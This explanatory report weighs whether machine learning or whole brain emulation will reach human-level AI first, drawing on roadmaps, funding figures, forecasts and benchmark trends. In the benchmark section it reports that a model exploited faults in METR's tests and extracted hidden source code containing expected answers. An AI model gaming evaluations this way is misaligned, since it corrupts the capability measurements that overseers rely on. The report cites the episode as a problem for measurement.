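# Why machine learning is expected to reach human-level AI before brain emulation does

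## What brain emulation is and why it once looked like a contender

Whole brain emulation is a proposed method of scanning a particular brain in fine detail, building a software model from the scan and running that model on a computer. Machine learning, the method behind today's chatbots, instead trains a program on data. Either could in principle lead to human-level AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Most people who have compared the two now expect machine learning to get there first. Around 2010 the question was much more open, and some well-informed people expected brain emulation to come first.

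### Copying a brain

A brain works largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Neurons connect at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike usually releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more likely or less likely to spike. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them, and connectomics is the making of such maps.

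The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of one machine in software on another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, while an emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, the model will most likely make something up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there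 isn't one.

The same authors set a floor for what counts. In the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a minimal brain emulation has to

- include approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to the individual synapse;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit with no internal geometry;
- run at the timescale on which neurons spike.

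"Approximately all" means 90% of neurons in one edition and 95% of neurons and brain volume in the other. A model that meets the five minimum conditions is only a candidate and may still be inaccurate. None of the conditions requires the synapses to change with experience, so a model could meet them all and be unable to learn anything new, which would disqualify it from most human jobs.

Even that minimum requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring and modelling the two together. Researchers record activity in a living animal, with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when a neuron is active. They map the wiring after death. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices, usually with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people proofread the traces to correct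 mistakes. Modelling means choosing equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and fitting the numbers in them. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a wiring map can't replace recordings because it doesn't show how fast or in what pattern the neurons fire, and because without recordings researchers have nothing to check the finished model against.

Scale is the other difficulty. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, according to the counts Zanichelli and colleagues use. Complete connectomes exist only at the small end of that range.

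### Machine learning and the three paths

A machine-learning model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. During training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, such as the next word of a sentence, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand. Researchers have found that the same method keeps producing better models as they add parameters, data and computing power, and that the prediction error falls along fairly regular curves. A developer can therefore get a better model, up to a point, by spending more on the same method.

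*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes three routes to human-level AI by how much each takes from the brain. De novo AI, which includes machine learning, takes nothing from the brain. Programmers devise the algorithms themselves and need only computing hardware and AI research. Brain-inspired AI, which Eth calls neuromorphic, borrows certain key features of the brain's design. It requires hardware and a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, though its builders can fill gaps in that understanding with their own algorithms. Emulation copies the brain of one particular person. It requires less conceptual understanding than brain-inspired AI but far more detailed knowledge of the brain, more hardware to run that detail and, in Eth's view, nanoscale probes inside living brains. A model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere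 between brain-inspired AI and emulation.

### The 2008 roadmap

The case for emulation as a serious competitor goes back to a workshop in May 2007 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, where experts in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing spent two days on what it would take to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the resulting roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, a year later. They argued that emulation had a well-defined goal that seemed reachable by extrapolating existing technology, whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. This comparison shaped the debate for years.

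They reasoned roughly that scientists could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, provided three assumptions hold. The first is that what a brain does is computable, or at least that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour. The second is that the brain has what physicists call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings can be summarised without loss. Computers have this property, so a programmer can follow the ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents that carry them. The third is that scientists can understand the individual components at that level and simulate them on a machine they could build. They would then need only a database of the parts and their connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of coherent oscillations, rhythms that some neuroscientists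 think bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythms matter and arise from the low-level properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not its builders understand why.

They did not claim that no understanding was necessary. Somebody has to know which data are relevant and how to tell whether a model is working. They also said that emulation is severely limited or infeasible if the brain has no suitable scale separation.

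The approach also let them count things, which was a large part of its appeal. They listed eleven possible levels of detail, from high-level mental modules down to quantum states. An informal poll of the workshop put the necessary level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. For the network of spiking neurons, a human brain has around 10¹⁵ connections; at 8 bytes each that is 8,000 terabytes, and on the price trends of the time a million dollars would buy that much memory by 2019. Processing looked harder:

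| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year a million dollars buys it (supercomputer trend) | Year a million dollars buys it (ordinary computer trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |

A tenfold error moved the dates by only about five years. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if emulating the brain at the electrical level is enough, full human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

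The roadmap's computing estimates have held up reasonably well. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second, both within a factor of ten of the roadmap's figures for spiking neurons. But emulation will arrive when the hardware becomes affordable only if the scans and neuron models are ready by then, and the roadmap had no comparable trend line for those. It sorted the necessary technologies by who had a reason to fund them, and concluded that the computer industry would supply the hardware anyway, while scanning huge volumes of tissue and working out function from images had few researchers and weak funding. It described this second group as the hardest to forecast, and named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

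The comparison also depended on the premise that building a mind from scratch requires a theory of how minds work. Copying a brain was attractive because it avoided that requirement. Training a model on data avoids it too, and by 2017 Eth was warning that with enough hardware it might be possible to brute-force human-level AI without understanding it well.

### The argument in the early 2010s

People who worried about advanced AI argued over the same comparison on internet forums through the first half of the 2010s, often because they wanted to know which research deserved funding. Those who took emulation seriously reasoned that the brain already works, so they knew emulation could be done, and the roadmap described roughly what it would involve. AI might be ten years off or a hundred, and nobody had good grounds for preferring either number. To dismiss emulation, a person would need real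 confidence that AI was only a decade or two away.

The usual reply compared intelligence to flight. Engineers built aeroplanes by finding the principle of lift and using it, not by scanning a bird, and the argument went that they would do the same with intelligence. Some people thought they already had the principle, which was prediction, or data compression, which is much the same thing, because a program that can compress a stream of observations must have found the regularities in it.

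The defenders of emulation had decent answers to this. One pointed out that an abacus is easier to build than Stonehenge but didn't necessarily come first, because what matters is how hard it is to work out what to build. Perfect general-purpose compression is uncomputable, and approximating it by running every possible program for up to an hour each would take nearly 400 years for programs of up to 24 bits, even if only one in ten used its full hour. Real compressors worked because programmers had built in the relevant regularities beforehand. The bird analogy was also shaky, because much of what people mean by intelligence is unspoken knowledge of the human world, which a robot butler needs and which has no equivalent in an aeroplane.

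Disagreement over method weakened the case for AI. Different researchers favoured logical inference, probabilistic reasoning, graphical models and layered learning networks. According to one advocate, any competent researcher would promise human-level AI in five to fifteen years if their own preferred approach was funded. With so many competing promises, outsiders had little reason to believe any of them.

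The aeroplane camp has done better than its arguments at the time justified. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they absorb much of the unspoken knowledge that the butler was supposed to lack. But nobody in those exchanges could show how to get from compression to intelligence, and critics were right to point this out.

Some of the enthusiasm for emulation was a preference for it to come first more than a forecast that it would. Eth argued that emulation was the safest of the three paths to complete first because an emulated person would already have human values such as compassion. Following Bostrom, he ranked brain-inspired AI as the least safe because it would be as messy as a brain, and so hard to align with human values, but wouldn't start with those values.

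### Hanson's world of emulations

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest picture of a world in which emulation comes first. Hanson, an economist, supposes that cheap emulations, or "ems", become available within perhaps a century, and uses standard economics and social science to work out what happens next. In a talk on the book, he described the familiar technical requirements, which are scans fine enough to show which cells connect to which, and a model of how each kind of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

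Because ems can be copied, one em trained to do a job can become a workforce of a million. Hanson expects that once about a thousand people have been scanned and compete for jobs as ems, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Factories can then produce workers as fast as they produce machines, so the economy might double every few weeks. In his scenario, most ems run much faster than a human brain, typically a thousand times faster, and many are temporary copies that end after finishing a short task. Biological humans live comfortably and do very little of the work.

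Two of Hanson's assumptions matter for which comes first. He supposes that brains will remain poorly understood even after people can copy them, so that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. If people understood brains well enough to do more, they could presumably also build a brain-inspired AI with no em in it. He also judges, from the rate of progress in other kinds of AI, that the field will be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrive. Eth pointed out that this implies a long gap between ems and other human-level AI. Emulations would have to become cheaper than human labour in most jobs, and the economy would have to settle around them, before anyone built another kind of human-level AI, including ems who could be working on it at a thousand times human speed. Most of the book describes what an em economy would be like, but the claim that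 one will come, and last long enough to be worth describing, depends heavily on that estimate of slow progress in AI.

Many people now think that machine learning will reach human-level AI on its own, with emulation still a long way off. Others think that brain research will affect the outcome by contributing to AI before it produces an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues against doing the research at all for this reason, since any partial understanding powerful enough to be useful would probably reach AI developers. Some still think emulation could come first, at least if AI progress falls short of what the first group expects.

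## The argument that machine learning gets there first

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, sets out in detail the view that machine learning will reach human-level AI on its own. Its author mainly wanted to know whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, and concluded that they would probably come too late to help. The author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Human brain emulation looks decades away, unless somebody builds such an AI first and uses it to speed up the work.

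Developers judge a machine-learning model by its outputs, so they need neither a theory of the brain nor a copy of it. They can sell each improved model, which helps to pay for the next, while an unfinished emulation earns very little. Money and people have therefore gone overwhelmingly to machine learning, and forecasters expect the two technologies to arrive at dates that are far apart. Many of the memo's numbers are rough estimates the author made with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so they are more reliable for rough size than for exact values.

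### Judging a model by its outputs

A developer training a language model can usually find out quickly whether a change to the method helped. The model doesn't have to match any correct set of internal parameters, so it can succeed by solving a problem in a way that no brain does. Schons (2026), who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project and would like to see emulation succeed, points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that language models can finish a sentence as a person would while using an architecture quite unlike the brain's.

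An emulation has to match one particular system. The memo divides the job into scanning a brain and working out the rules by which its neurons respond and change. A mistake in either can spoil the result, and some mistakes are hard to correct. For example, scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later finds it failed to record an important molecule can't scan that brain again.

For this reason the author thinks that any sensible project would scan and test at least one whole mouse brain before trying a human one. Each round of building, testing and correcting would take about two months on an optimistic estimate. Experiments on the rules are also slow, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Schons doubts that AI tools will shorten the whole process as much as people hope, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps and the speed of the chemistry limits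 many of them.

This step shows that machine learning needs less knowledge and gets faster feedback, but not that it will reach human level. Training against outputs works best where there are plenty of outputs to learn from and an easy way to score them, and some human work, such as running a company for several years, offers neither. Emulation has an advantage here, since the human brain already does everything that human-level AI is supposed to do. Whether output-based training reaches human level depends on whether AI capabilities keep growing.

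### Who pays for the work

The largest technology companies are spending far more than any brain project. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totaled the capital spending that four of them planned for 2026, as of the end of October: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Most of the money is going to AI, according to a New York Times report relayed in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

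The memo uses the *State of Brain Emulation Report*'s estimate that worldwide funding for basic neuroscience is about $0.5 billion a year. By that estimate, the four companies are spending more than 1,400 times as much. But the memo's author notes that the report gives no source for the figure, and that Claude thought $2–4 billion more reasonable, which would lower the ratio to between 180 and 370. Total neuroscience spending is about $30 billion, but most of that goes to research on disease.

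Capital spending is also a poor match for research grants, because it buys data centres that serve customers as well as train models. The memo's appendix has a fairer comparison, which puts worldwide AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year. That is 25 to 400 times the spending on basic neuroscience, depending on the figures used. Emulation gets a small part of the neuroscience money, probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

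The gap in staffing is similar. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. OpenAI alone employs several thousand people, though by no means all are researchers. A small field also can't grow quickly. The memo's author argues that even a billion dollars would have essentially no useful effect if human-level AI is less than five years away, because hiring and training people and building laboratories take years.

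Emulation has trouble attracting money partly because the intermediate products aren't worth much to customers. The memo's author expects a human emulation with fixed synapses, as in most brain models so far, to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, and estimates that even a complete one would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run. Schons describes uses for good brain models short of a complete emulation, such as running some mental-health experiments on a computer before trying them in living subjects. These uses give a research foundation good reason to fund them, but their market is much smaller than the one for chatbots and coding tools.

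Sales do not yet fully pay for the next model, though. Demand is real, as Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing power to AI developers, grew 37% in its latest quarter. But Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had fallen 70% in a year to about $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta told investors that its Muse model was still very expensive to run, and that it expected a tenfold improvement in cost efficiency to make the model profitable once revenue had grown. For now, older businesses and investors are paying for much of the build-out, in the expectation that sales will catch up.

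AI spending could fall sharply if investors lose patience, but even a 90% cut wouldn't change the comparison, because the four companies would still be spending more than $70 billion a year. The more serious objection is that the gap is partly a choice. The memo's author accepts that emulation would arrive meaningfully sooner if it were funded on AI's current scale, and doesn't expect this to happen before human-level AI. That prediction seems right, but it means that the expected dates reflect where the money has gone as well as how hard each problem is.

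### When forecasters expect emulation

The most commonly quoted date for brain emulation is 2064. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, for example, gives it as Anders Sandberg's median prediction. The figure comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) by Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap.

Sandberg wrote a program that generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it chose at random:

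- the level of biological detail that an emulation needs;
- a project budget between a million and a billion dollars;
- a curve for the future price of computing;
- a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning begins;
- how long the scanning technology then takes, typically about ten years;
- how long scientists take to learn to turn a scan into a working model, which Sandberg considered the hardest part to estimate and gave a much wider spread.

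Brain emulation arrives in a given future once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In 20% of the futures it never arrives, because computers never become good enough. Among the rest, a quarter have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% have it before 2040.

Quoting 2064 on its own leaves out that condition and how much the date depends on the curve fitted to computing prices. With an older set of price data, the median was 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that Sandberg had assumed the price of computing would soon stop falling. A later version of Sandberg's paper includes a run in which prices keep falling, but its median is 2115, because a simple exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster progress after 2000.

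Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the futures Sandberg simulated. Schons now thinks the central difficulty is getting enough biological data to set the neurons' parameters, so hardware may matter less than Sandberg expected. Sandberg described the model's inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to be very skeptical of its predictions.

Schons's estimate is more recent and gives earlier dates. It assumes that researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which he thinks could happen in three to eight years. After that, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic. The cost could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, as late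 as the end of the century. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would model a generic brain and wouldn't have any particular person's memories.

### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Forecasts for AI vary even more, partly because the forecasters are answering different questions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, about 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of the "first general AI system" by July 2026, and the combined date was October 2032. To count, a single system has to

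- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad academic exam and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

If human-level AI means matching people at cognitive work, the robotics condition is stricter than necessary. The exams are too weak a test, because a system could pass them and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

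*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a much higher bar, an AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such an AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, was 2047.

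This bar somewhat favors emulation in the comparison. A faithful copy of an ordinary person's brain would count as a working human emulation, even though it wouldn't outperform 90% of lawyers, accountants and engineers at their own jobs. An AI that could do nearly all ordinary office work might well exist years before one that met the panel's bar.

The memo says there is "essentially no overlap" between the dates for AI and emulation, and that nearly everyone who has thought about it agrees. The dates don't overlap in the memo's own AI forecast, but half of the expert panel's probability for human-level AI lies after 2050, and in Sandberg's model emulation has a 25% chance of arriving by 2053 if it arrives at all. AISafety.info reports that researchers tend to expect another kind of human-level AI before emulation, but that Hanson disagreed as of 2024, still expecting emulations to come before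 other cheap forms of human-level AI.

### How likely emulation is to come first

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the AI date. Suppose that the wait for each technology follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the wait follows the familiar bell curve. This suits waiting times, because they can't be negative and they sometimes run very long. Suppose also that the two waits are independent, so that learning one would say nothing about the other. The difference between their logarithms is then a bell curve too, and emulation comes first whenever that difference is below zero. The probability is

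P(emulation first) = Φ( −ln(m_E / m_A) / √(σ_E² + σ_A²) )

where m_E and m_A are the median waits for emulation and AI, σ_E and σ_A are the spreads of their logarithms, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

Sandberg's median date for emulation, 2064, is about 37 years after the end of 2026, and the Metaculus date for AI is about 6 years after it. If the two waits are independent and lognormal, each with a spread of 0.8, then each has about a two-in-three chance of falling between its median divided by 2.2 and its median multiplied by 2.2. AI would then probably arrive between 2029 and 2040, and emulation between the mid-2040s and about 2110. The natural logarithm of 37/6 is 1.82, and dividing it by √(0.64 + 0.64), or 1.13, gives 1.61. Φ(−1.61) is about 0.05, so emulation has about a 5% chance of coming first.

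With the expert panel's median of 2050, the wait for AI is about 23 years. The same steps give Φ(−0.42), which is about 34%. The choice of spread also matters, though much less when the AI date is late:

| Spread (both waits) | Emulation first, AI median late 2032 | Emulation first, AI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 37% |
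| 1.2 | 14% | 39% |

A spread of 0.8 is a judgement call. Sandberg's own range is narrower, with a spread of about 0.5 measured from today. Using 0.5 for emulation and 0.8 for AI gives emulation a 3% chance of coming first against the Metaculus date and a 31% chance against 2050. Using Schons's date of 2048 as the median for emulation makes more difference, and the chances are then 13% and slightly better than even. But he offered 2048 as an optimistic date, so it is probably too early for a median.

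The least realistic assumption is that progress in AI and progress in emulation are independent. AI already helps with emulation, for instance by tracing neurons through brain images, and cheaper computers help both, so faster progress in AI tends to mean faster progress in emulation. Emulation would still tend to finish second. Even with superhuman AI to help, the memo's author estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because tissue would still need preparing and mice would still need testing. Progress towards emulation could probably speed up AI too, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supposes.

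These links make the two waits rise and fall together, which makes emulation less likely to come first. If the logarithms of the two waits have a correlation of 0.5, emulation's 5% chance of coming first drops to about 1%, and its 34% chance to about 28%.

Other factors raise the chances that emulation comes first. An international halt to AI development, or a technical dead end in machine learning, could delay AI for decades without delaying emulation nearly as much. The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert saw a 20% chance that it won't. Sandberg's date, in turn, assumes that emulation will arrive at some point. The calculation ignores the chance that either assumption is wrong, and it isn't clear whether this makes its estimate of emulation's chances too high or too low.

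For a reader who accepts the 2032 date, the other inputs matter little. None of the spreads in the table gives emulation more than a 14% chance of coming first, and the links between the two technologies mostly lower that chance. The argument is much weaker for a reader who accepts 2050. Differences in funding and method still favour machine learning, but emulation has roughly a one-in-three chance of coming first, and a modest improvement in its prospects would make the odds close to even.

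## Whether AI capabilities will keep growing to human level

The 2032 date for human-level AI assumes that models keep improving at roughly their recent pace. Several groups have measured that pace and found it fast, but their measurements cover some kinds of work much better than others.

### How scaling works

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The regular curve that its prediction error follows is roughly

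L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the computing power, or compute, that goes into the training, L₀ is the error that no amount of training can remove, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Because b is small, progress is expensive. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the removable error. But a developer can use the curve to estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it.

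The amount of data has to grow with the compute, because a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it. Researchers also find training methods that reach the same error with less compute. If a developer triples its compute in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, the result is roughly what nine times the compute would have given with the old methods.

The second stage has grown in importance since 2024. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI used this method to train o1, previewed in September 2024 as the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

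OpenAI has published the pretraining error of a series of its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He thinks nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The error has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI compute, suspects the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. But if the figures are right, AI kept progressing even though one of its two main sources of progress stalled for almost three years.

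### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects tasks from software engineering and research, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. It then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results:

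P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives these estimates for some leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
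| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR later corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In the original estimates, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including the failed attempts that METR had left out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, a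 possible bias that remains untested.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet look larger than it was. It has little effect on later models, whose horizons still doubled about every four months between February and November 2025.

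METR then began to run out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the set as "now nearly saturated". In the spring it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also made horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depended so heavily on how METR scored these attempts that it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

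In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The exponential trend continued on work that a program can check, according to an MIT Technology Review article relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

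The research organisation Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the new reasoning training. A rise of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling roughly every four months, close to what METR found. Both measures rely mostly on checkable tasks, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

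ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. It consists of small video-game-like environments with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% by July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra's score is the fair one to compare with earlier models because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which the foundation uses to compare developers on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, which shows what a model can do with the right software around it.

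### Whether real work has improved as fast

Doing well on benchmarks doesn't show human-level ability. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while much of a person's job is working out what to do and whether it went well. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, makes the most detailed version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' use of AI. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends had suggested 80% success on tasks 33 to 41 times as long. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

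Some of the gap comes from how METR times people, since its tasks can take a generally skilled programmer up to ten times as long as they take an expert in the field. The rest probably comes from messier work.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing. In September he had read OpenAI's first set of results, for January to July, as flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described success rates as generally rising over those months, though people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI published an update in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives the estimated share of tasks that its agents completed on their own:

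| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results show progress, but they support Naam on reliability. On METR's curve, fitted through the middle of each range, the 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months. OpenAI's agents are quickly getting better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but much more slowly at finishing short ones reliably. The 80% figures are rough, because they come from extending the curve well below the range of the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed as staff learned what to hand over.

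The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

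Judgement is the hardest ability to measure, and AI still does poorly at it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR did rate the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI researchers said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One pretraining specialist still expected to pick promising ideas better than the models did, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

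The criticism is right that benchmark trends alone can't show when AI will reach human level, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will arrive before brain emulation. If models on real work are 33 times behind their benchmark scores, they are about five doublings behind, and at one doubling every four months they would catch up in 20 months. The gap would affect which technology arrives first only if it kept widening for decades, or if models' judgement stopped improving.

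### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI also helps with AI research, which could keep the trend going or make it steeper. Anthropic has set a threshold: AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes what METR found in 11 weeks inside the company. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, at least on work that is easy to measure, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The models could have been improving anywhere from 1.3 to three times as fast.

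METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to check. One published result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

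The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reasonably suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

So the doubling may be real, but it comes from one company and mostly from the kind of task on which AI does best. If research comes to depend on judgement that models lack, faster coding will help less and less. Still, a recent speedup in the company's progress is not an early sign of a stall.

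### What could slow the growth

Money is the nearest limit to AI growth. Capital spending at the four largest technology companies has been growing about 1.7 times a year. At that rate, it would rise from about $730 billion this year to more than $10 trillion in 2031, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending can't grow that fast for long, even if investors stay enthusiastic.

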